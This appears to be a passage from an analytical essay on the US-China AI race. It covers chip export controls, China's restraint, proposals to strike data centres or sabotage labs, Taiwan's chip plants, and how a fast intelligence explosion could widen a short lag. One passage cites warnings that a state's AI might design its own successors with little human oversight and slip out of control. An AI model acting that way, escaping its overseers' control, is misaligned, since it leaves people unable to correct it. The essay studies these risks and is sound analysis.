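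Alibaba and ByteDance even suggested changes to the conditions for H200 sales, which Nvidia's lawyer passed on to American officials, according to a congressional summary of his testimony in The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback*. The same article mentions that a Chinese university with close ties to the army bought H200s in October despite being on an American blacklist. Chinese companies don't seem desperate, since those that can buy, rent, smuggle or lobby for chips still have reason to think they will get some.

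China has also used the controls to build up its own chip industry. Alibaba is training its next Qwen model on chips it designed, and DeepSeek is reportedly using Huawei's. When the November rule came out, shares in the AI developers MiniMax and Z.ai fell by more than 6%, while shares in SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, rose by as much as 9%. Investors evidently expected the rule to hurt Chinese AI in the short run but create customers for Chinese chips.

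Most Chinese developers still publish their best models, which has made the models popular abroad, including in the United States. That may be changing, because Beijing has proposed export controls on Chinese AI tools that can hack and are trained on sensitive data. If China started to keep its strongest models secret, the United States would find it harder to time an attack, but each side would be more likely to misjudge the other.

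### What Chinese officials say about AI

Chen Yixin, who heads China's ministry of state security, published an article in September 2026 about the threats AI poses to the country. His main concern was that "hostile forces and individuals with ulterior motives" might use it against China's political system, for instance by spreading rumours with fake audio and video. He also named Claude and GPT as examples of systems that make it easier to find security flaws and turn them into weapons, and warned that some countries and groups could now carry out complex hacking.

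Chen therefore already sees American AI as a danger to China, but because of what people can do with it today. In The Korea Times' account, he doesn't warn that one country might use AI to dominate the rest. A country six months behind in hacking has reason to worry about its computer networks until it catches up, but attacking American data centres would be an odd way to protect them when it could improve its own defences.

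Other Chinese leaders have called for faster AI development and technological self-reliance, along with control of the risks and a global system of governance. The call for self-reliance is a response to the fear of losing access to American technology. Its advocates must believe that China can eventually manage without that technology, but they need not expect China to catch up within a year.

Jacob Stokes's report for CNAS considers four interpretations of China's pursuit of AGI and concludes that it is a messy mixture of all four. AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but it does not guide the Chinese AI community as it guides Silicon Valley, and may never do so. This agrees with Delaney's report that influential people in China are more sceptical about superintelligence. American officials talk about the race in much more decisive terms. David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on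 AI, said that "every month counts."

Chinese officials have often threatened retaliation over chips, but their statements in November and December 2026 did not link AI or chip controls to military force. On 4 December a foreign ministry spokesman condemned the creation of a "technological iron curtain", which evokes the Cold War but isn't a threat of war. Officials may still be discussing force in private. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme in the 1960s without telling the public, and Chinese officials would have at least as much reason to keep any such plans secret.

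### Explaining China's restraint

There is no public evidence that China has attacked an American AI laboratory. One explanation is that catching up still looks possible. Even after the November rule, China has its own chips and researchers, some foreign chips and perhaps a little distillation. 80,000 Hours estimates that China is six and a half months behind, and Saif Khan estimates that losing distillation could nearly double the lag. If it did, and the loss of rented and smuggled chips added up to three months, China would be about 16 months behind at most. That would be a serious setback, but not a permanent one at the present pace of progress, so the controls have not yet ended the hope of catching up.

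Fear of retaliation is another explanation, and it has some support in Chinese sources. When Global Times discussed the idea of American strikes on Chinese data centres, it noted that both countries have nuclear weapons and said the implication needed no elaboration. The newspaper evidently expects the threat of nuclear retaliation to protect Chinese data centres, and Chinese leaders who agree must expect it to protect American ones too. But that fear would do less to deter a deniable cyberattack, so it can't be the full explanation.

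China's treatment of the H200 is better evidence that its leaders do not expect a decisive breakthrough soon. The government spent much of 2026 discouraging Chinese companies from buying the H200, which was better than most chips China could make, in order to protect the domestic chip industry. Engadget reports that it was also worried about hidden vulnerabilities in chips that had passed through the United States. A government that thought the race would be over in two years would probably want every chip it could get despite these concerns.

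One weakness of this evidence is that for most of 2026 Chinese companies could rent even better chips abroad, so refusing the H200 hurt them less than it seems. The November rule changes that. If Beijing now lets in the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong and drops its demands that companies buy Chinese ones, that would suggest it feels more urgency than before. If it leaves them there, it probably still expects a long race.

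China may also have refrained from force because its control of minerals gives it better leverage. Dexter Roberts of the Atlantic Council told The Business Times that export controls upset Chinese leaders more than almost anything else, except perhaps Taiwan. Yet they responded to the November rule by warning of countermeasures, welcoming Trump and postponing the minerals ban. Tighter controls did not make China more aggressive, at least in the first few weeks. This is slight evidence against the idea that blocking a follower makes it more aggressive, but the blocking was recent and incomplete, and China was not facing an American AGI.

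### Russia and Iran

Russia has much less hope of catching up than China. According to *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026), the new limits on data centres also apply to companies based in Russia. If a state attacks because it can't catch up, Russia should be more likely than China to sabotage American AI, as Delaney suggested.

Russia's conduct doesn't clearly show this. European governments have accused it of sabotage in their countries since it invaded Ukraine in 2022, but the war is enough to explain that. In September Anthropic reported that a group linked to Russian intelligence had stolen a drone's vision software. That software is also useful in a war, and the group copied it rather than destroying it. In November President Putin joined Trump and Xi in Shenzhen for talks that were to cover strategic stability between major powers, according to India TV's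 *China calls new US semiconductor restrictions 'economic coercion' ahead of Trump-Xi meeting*.

Russia may be calm about AI because its nuclear weapons protect it from conquest, or because its leaders don't think AGI is close. Its example suggests that being hopelessly behind is not enough to make a state attack AI laboratories. We can't infer from it what Russia would do if the United States announced a breakthrough.

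Iran is further behind still, and it has attacked data centres. In 2026 its missiles hit Amazon facilities in the Gulf and, TechRadar reports, knocked some American military systems offline. But Iran was in a conflict with the United States at the time, and the data centres were helping its enemy, so it had reason to attack them without worrying about future AI. The strikes do show that data centres are vulnerable to missiles, and that a state already at war may not treat them as civilian buildings.

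### Stokes on striking Chinese data centres

The most explicit recent discussion of force comes from the leading state. In *Superpowers and AGI*, published on 27 August 2026, Stokes divides the future into four phases. In the first, both countries are pursuing AGI. In the second, one is about to get it. In the third, only one has it, and in the fourth, both do.

He considers missile strikes both before and after China has AGI, though he thinks cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation." At an event after the report came out, he said American agencies should start assessing what intelligence they would need to justify such actions. He recognises that this could be difficult, because AGI may arrive gradually or in a way that no one outside the laboratory can observe.

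Stokes's report shows that someone close to American policymaking can see the loss of a lead of several months as a possible reason for force. It isn't evidence that the United States plans to bomb anything, because Stokes, who worked in the Obama White House, is no longer in government and recommends preparing for a decision rather than launching an attack. He considers acting when China is only on the verge of AGI, even if it isn't far ahead. Burdette and Demelash, and Bas and Coe, consider this motive, the leader's, more dangerous than the follower's.

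Global Times replied that efforts to contain China's technology had turned into "fantasies of force," and complained that CNAS has close ties to the US government and that some of these ideas could later become policy. In the formal models, a lagging state that hopes to catch up holds back only if it trusts the leader not to attack in the meantime. Chinese leaders who thought the report reflected American intentions would have less reason to wait, even if they were confident of catching up.

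### Should the United States try to widen its lead?

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argues for a larger American lead because it would allow the United States to slow down. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which Qian quotes at length, he reasons that if democracies slow AI development by more than their lead, projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party will overtake them. He therefore wants to keep the lead "as large as possible." With a six-month lead, for example, the United States could spend up to six months making its AI safer.

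The argument appeals to anyone worried about a dangerous race, because a country that is barely ahead can't stop to fix a problem without losing its lead. If the United States did use the extra time to slow down, China would also get closer, which would probably weaken its motive for an attack.

But Amodei's calculation assumes that China will keep its pace when America slows down. The Hindustan Times points out that Chinese companies that depend on distillation would slow down too. If American companies cut them off, the Chinese companies could be forced to develop their own methods, and the American companies would lose this influence over their pace. A six-month lead over companies that depend on distillation could therefore leave more room for caution than a one-year lead over companies that don't.

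Qian doubts that any lead would be large enough. She expects the need to get ahead first to become a permanent argument against slowing down. China also cannot tell whether the United States wants a larger lead for safety or for domination. Even if one American government sincerely planned to use the time for safety, its successor might prefer to race. Amodei's proposal would reassure China more if it specified how large a lead was enough and let outsiders verify the slowdown.

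Critics of the chip controls also question the reason for wanting a lead. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces the policy to a fear that China would reach AGI first and use it to gain unspecified advantages. If AGI gives no decisive advantage, the controls create hostility for little benefit. They may also persuade Chinese leaders that Washington believes in such an advantage, since it is willing to make large sacrifices to keep them from it. Huang gives a different reason for selling chips, which is that sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. 80,000 Hours observes that this argument also suits Nvidia's business.

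Closing every route to catching up could plausibly make China desperate, though there is no sign of this so far. If Mueller's comparison with Japan in 1941 is apt, it would be safer to leave China some way to keep up, such as older chips or access to published models. But the same chips would help China's army, and the United States might be tempted to strike if China were close behind. Neither policy removes the risk of war, and the choice depends on which government seems more likely to attack.

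### Taiwan's chip plants

Taiwan is the most likely place for such desperation to lead to war. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes Nvidia's most advanced chips, mostly on the island, which Beijing claims as its territory and has long threatened to take by force. China already wants Taiwan for reasons unrelated to AI. The chip plants may add another, because they are the one part of the American AI industry that China could reach without attacking American soil.

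Export controls reduce what China would lose if Taiwan's chip plants were destroyed, an effect their supporters may not intend. China would still suffer, because American chips made in those plants were expected to supply about two-thirds of its computing power by the end of 2027, but each new restriction reduces what it gets from them. The United States would lose far more. It now makes about 50 times as much AI computing power each year as China does, an advantage it could not keep for long without Taiwan.

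Stopping Taiwan's chip plants would be a poor way to prevent an American breakthrough that was only months away. The chips already in American data centres would keep working, and the United States would keep its advantage of 16 to 1 for some time. China would gain only as those chips became outdated and the Americans couldn't replace them, which would take years. A cyberattack on the laboratory would be more useful to a Chinese government that feared an imminent breakthrough. A move against Taiwan makes more sense for a government that expects a long race and has given up hope of getting enough chips to compete.

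Capturing Taiwan's chip plants intact would be even less promising, because they need foreign machines and materials to run. An invasion could also bring in the United States and risk nuclear war, a danger that has probably restrained both countries. Chip controls alone therefore seem unlikely to cause a war over Taiwan. They could still matter in a crisis that began over something else, such as a declaration of independence, if Chinese leaders thought the plants were now helping only their rival.

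## How a fast takeoff would change the value of a short lag

Estimates of how soon China could catch up assume that AI will keep improving at about its present pace. If progress became much faster, China could stay the same number of months behind while the difference between its AI and America's became enormous.

### How the same lag becomes a larger gap

If the leading state's AI doubles in capability every four months and a follower reaches each level four months later, the follower always has half the leader's capability. If AI instead doubles every month in both countries and the lag is still four months, the leader's capability doubles four times during that lag, so the follower has only a sixteenth of it.

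The gap stays the same size in each example because the doubling time doesn't change. If the doubling time keeps shrinking, the gap keeps growing. In an extreme case, capability is proportional to 1/s, where s is the number of months left until the formula gives infinite capability. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026) shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that this curve results if AI that is twice as capable improves four times as fast. A follower four months behind has the capability the leader had when s was four months larger, so the leader is (s + 4)/s times as capable as the follower. The table sets the leader's capability at 1 when s is 12.

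| Leader's months to the limit | Leader's capability | Follower's capability | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | 0.75 | 1.33 |
| 4 | 3 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 12 | 2.4 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 120 | 2.9 | 41 |

In the roughly 27 days between the last two rows, the leader's AI becomes ten times as capable, while the follower's improves by about a fifth.

Real progress would run into limits that this formula omits. AI improves in rounds, with each system helping to build the next. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time. Capability can become infinite by a certain date only if AI completes infinitely many rounds before then, so the generation time would have to shrink rapidly towards zero. Ord thinks this is highly unlikely. Improving the software around a model may take seconds, but better pre-training takes months and a new kind of chipmaking machine takes decades.

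Progress can still accelerate dangerously without approaching infinity. Ord gives the example of a system that improves by 10% in one month, 20% in the next, then 30%, and so on. On that path, a leader with a four-month lead would be about 2.4 times as capable as the follower after four months, 7 times as capable after eight months and 18 times as capable after a year.

Ord finds it plausible that progress in an intelligence explosion would accelerate as AI took over the research, continue at a steady but much faster rate once the rounds of improvement could get no shorter, and finally level off. If a follower took the same path, its gap with the leader would widen, stay wide and then close, but the leader might use its advantage before then. The follower's progress might also level off at a lower capability if it had worse chips or less training data.

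These ratios depend on the scale used to measure capability. Ord points out that chess programs gain a roughly constant number of rating points a year, but their odds of beating a given player grow exponentially. "Half the capability" therefore makes most sense for something countable, such as the amount of research an AI system can do in a day.

### Is AI speeding up its own progress?

How much a fast takeoff threatens a follower depends partly on which kind of progress accelerates. In *Three types of intelligence explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) distinguish an explosion driven by better software alone, one that adds better chip technology, and a "full-stack" explosion that adds chip production too. They expect a software explosion to concentrate power in one country or company, and a full-stack explosion to spread it across many countries and industries. The software explosion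 is the most threatening to a follower. It could also happen inside existing data centres, so satellite images would show nothing new.

In September 2026, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimated whether this software loop is strong enough to sustain itself, meaning that progress would keep accelerating even if companies added no more researchers or computing power. They trace the loop in three steps:

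1. More research makes AI software more efficient. Both research effort and efficiency have roughly tripled each year, so 15% more effort eventually brings about 15% more efficiency.
2. More efficient software makes AI more capable. A 15% gain in efficiency adds about one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index.
3. More capable AI makes research more productive. For the loop to sustain itself, each extra point must raise research productivity by at least 15%.

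To estimate the third step, Cunningham and colleagues compare two of Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was still in doubt whether AI helped programmers. In a later survey, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them four times as productive, which is about 9% a point over 16 points. A rate of 15% a point would have made them about nine times as productive. The researchers think even the fourfold figure is too high. They also cite a survey by the research organisation METR, in which technical workers reported a gain of 1.4 to 2 times. A twofold gain would be only about 4% a point.

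The loop therefore doesn't seem strong enough yet, but the margin is uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list another estimate in which software efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. With that figure and everything else unchanged, the threshold falls to about 7% a point, below the 9% estimate. They also think the benefit of each extra point has been rising, so an average over the past two years may understate the current benefit.

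Several things could stop an acceleration early. Even if AI gives researchers many more ideas, they may not have enough computing power to test them. AI might also improve only part of the process. If training a model involves two equally expensive tasks and AI makes one of them free, the total cost falls only by half, and progress then slows until something improves the other task. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. A follower would fall behind during the spurt and catch up after it.

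Some improvements also work better at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues cite research in which software progress brought a 2.5-fold gain a year for the largest models but only a 1.5-fold gain for small ones. A follower with fewer chips might therefore gain less from the leader's methods, even if it stole them all.

Self-reported measurements from the laboratories suggest faster work. Fortune (2026) reported in June that, by Anthropic's account, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company adopted, and its engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. More code doesn't necessarily mean more progress. Anthropic also compared research decisions by AI and human researchers, and according to Cunningham and colleagues, Mythos Preview made the better decision 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025. OpenAI said in July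 that the share of its research computing power used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months, though that share must have started at 1% or less.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that AI able to design and develop its own successor without people does not yet exist and is not inevitable, but could come sooner than most institutions are ready for. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark says there is a more than 60% chance that an AI model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028.

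In August 2025, METR published forecasts of a different event, a tripling by 2029 in the growth rate of computing power adjusted for better software. The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median experienced forecaster 8%. Both forecasts predate the 2026 models. An AI could also train its successor without causing this acceleration if new ideas became harder to find as fast as AI got better at finding them. But if the doubling time did fall from four months to a third of that, a follower four months behind would have an eighth of the leader's capability instead of half.

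### Could a rival a few months behind keep up?

Delaney and Wildeford doubted that either the United States or China could gain a decisive lead, because the gap between their AI was narrow. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that a country whose AI could do all the research by itself might expand that research enormously and leap to superintelligence, leaving its rivals "in the dust". They quote Dario Amodei's view that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". They argue that governments can't base their security on the hope that AI companies are wrong about this.

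A lead of a few months could be worth far more during a fast takeoff than it is now. How much more depends on what the follower can do during those months.

A follower might steal the leader's model late in the takeoff. Suppose the capability of the leader's AI doubles every month, and the follower is four months behind but needs only two months to put a stolen copy to work. The theft would give the follower a quarter of the leader's capability instead of a sixteenth, and it could use the copy for its own research. But the advantage of each theft would fade quickly, and the leader's AI could help keep spies out.

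The follower's own AI would also speed up its research, but this is already part of the assumption of a constant four-month lag, under which the follower accelerates just as the leader did, four months later. Without that acceleration, the lag would lengthen too. Suppose the leader's AI begins to double in capability every month, and the follower's reaches the same starting point four months later but doubles only every two months because the follower has fewer chips. When the follower's AI starts doubling, the leader's is already 16 times as capable. Four months later it is 64 times as capable, and the lag has grown to six months. Delaney suggests that a state with a large enough lead could also use it to interfere with its rivals' AI development.

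Turning capability into military power also takes time. The sceptics whom Rendall and colleagues cite point out that even brilliant ideas have to pass through procurement and production. That delay could let a follower catch up before the leader could use its lead. Hendrycks and Khoja expect a state with superhuman scientists and engineers to develop and field weapons much faster than its rivals, which would leave a follower less time. Cyberattacks don't need factories, so in the first few months of a fast takeoff a follower would probably have more to fear from hacking than from new weapons.

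A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, is much more pessimistic about coming second. It describes the winner's monopoly on AGI as "near infinite" and fatal for the loser. But it predicts a rush to launch an unfinished and unsafe system before the rival does. Rushing gives a follower an alternative to waiting or attacking, and a short lag makes it more attractive. A state four months behind might take the lead by skipping safety tests, which a state three years behind could not do. A fast takeoff could therefore make a close follower more likely to cause an accident than to start a war.

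### The takeoff speeds at which an attack is most tempting

If takeoff is slow, a follower a few months behind doesn't lose much and can wait. If it is very fast, the follower may not realise what is happening until the leader is too strong to stop. Delaney describes this trade-off and thinks a takeoff lasting months to years would probably give China time to notice and respond. A follower's motive to attack could be strongest between the two extremes, where it could see a decisive lead coming in time to prevent it.

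A simple calculation with invented figures illustrates how the lag affects this range. Assume that AI capability in each country doubles every four months until it reaches a certain level, the same for both, and then suddenly starts to double faster. Assume also that the leader gains a decisive advantage when its AI is ten times as capable as the follower's, and that the follower needs one month to notice, decide and strike.

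| Follower's lag | Doubling times at which it has both a reason and enough time to attack |
|---|---|
| 2 months | 10 to 18 days |
| 4 months | 12 to 37 days |
| 8 months | 19 to 73 days |

If AI doubles more slowly than this, the follower speeds up before the leader is ten times ahead, so the follower has no decisive advantage to prevent. If AI doubles more quickly, the leader is ten times ahead within a month, before the follower can act. The dangerous range narrows as the lag shortens. In this example, it disappears if the follower needs as long to respond as to catch up.

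The prospect of catching up soon can therefore restrain a lagging state even during a takeoff, but over a smaller range of speeds than at today's pace. In this example, a state eight months behind at today's pace faces a gap of four to one, and its leaders would never want to attack. If AI began to double every month, they would have both a reason to attack and time to do it, even though their country would still be eight months behind and they might be just as confident of staying that close.

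The calculation depends heavily on what ratio counts as decisive, and for a nuclear-armed state there may be no such ratio. Speed also affects which kinds of attack are feasible. A month might be enough to launch a cyberattack that a government had already prepared, but it would be very little time to decide on missile strikes that could start a nuclear war.

Hendrycks and Khoja's argument depends on this middle range, where takeoff is fast enough to leave behind a rival that is only months away but slow enough for that rival to sabotage it. David Abecassis, a critic of MAIM, warned that the decisive stage might last only days or weeks, leaving rivals no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put it at months to years. But if it took years, a rival a few months behind would have a much better chance of keeping up and less need for sabotage.

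A government that expected a takeoff too fast to stop might decide to strike before the takeoff began. It would then be risking a war based on a forecast, which most governments would probably find very hard to justify, especially if their officials still thought of superintelligence as science fiction.

Hendrycks and Khoja come close to arguing that a state becomes more dangerous when it loses hope of catching up. They suggest that a country with weak AI, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. This is a prediction from their theory, not a report of Russian thinking.

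A follower that was certain to catch up might still attack for fear that the leader would lose control of its AI. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that this could happen to a state whose AI was designing its own successors with little human oversight, and they expect even that state's allies to be alarmed. Having the same AI four months later would not remove the danger, so the follower would want to stop the leader's project, and perhaps its own as well.

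### Why the dangerous period would be hard to recognise

Hendrycks and Khoja propose that sabotage would be justified once a huge fleet of AI systems is developing the next generation entirely by itself. In practice, companies hand over research to AI gradually. A laboratory where AI writes 80% of the code has not reached that point, but a rival couldn't easily tell when people had stopped making the remaining important decisions.

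Full automation might also be the wrong warning sign. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, progress can accelerate by itself while people still do some of the research, and full automation can occur without acceleration if further improvements become too hard to find. A state that waited for full automation before attacking could act too late in the first case and needlessly in the second.

Ord shows that measuring progress over a limited period can't confirm or rule out an explosion without strong assumptions about how capability affects further progress. A growth spurt and the beginning of an explosion could look the same for months. Even researchers inside the laboratory with complete data might disagree about which was happening.

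Hendrycks and Khoja reply, as Delaney does, that deterrence can work without a precise threshold. A vague threshold helps to restrain the state under threat, but the state making the threat still has to decide when to carry it out, and to do that it needs to know how close its rival is to a decisive lead.

Secrecy makes that decision harder. Unlike aircraft or missiles, AI is difficult to count, as Rendall and colleagues note, and tests of its capabilities are often inaccurate. If a laboratory stopped publishing its models, a foreign government might take the silence as a sign of a takeoff and attack during a growth spurt that would soon have ended. Or it might keep relying on tests of the last public model, which would keep the peace at first, and learn about the takeoff only when it was too late to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that poor visibility and the possibility of sudden breakthroughs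 could push states to escalate early or by mistake.

Ord suggests requiring leading laboratories to report their generation times, meaning how long each round of improvement takes. A rival that saw these figures could interpret its lag much better. A follower four months behind would be one round behind if each round took four months, but about 17 rounds behind if each took a week. If generation times were long, the follower could be reassured that it still had time to catch up. If they suddenly fell, it would learn that it might not, and roughly how long it had left to attack. A leading state in the middle of a takeoff would therefore have a strong reason to stop sharing the figures.
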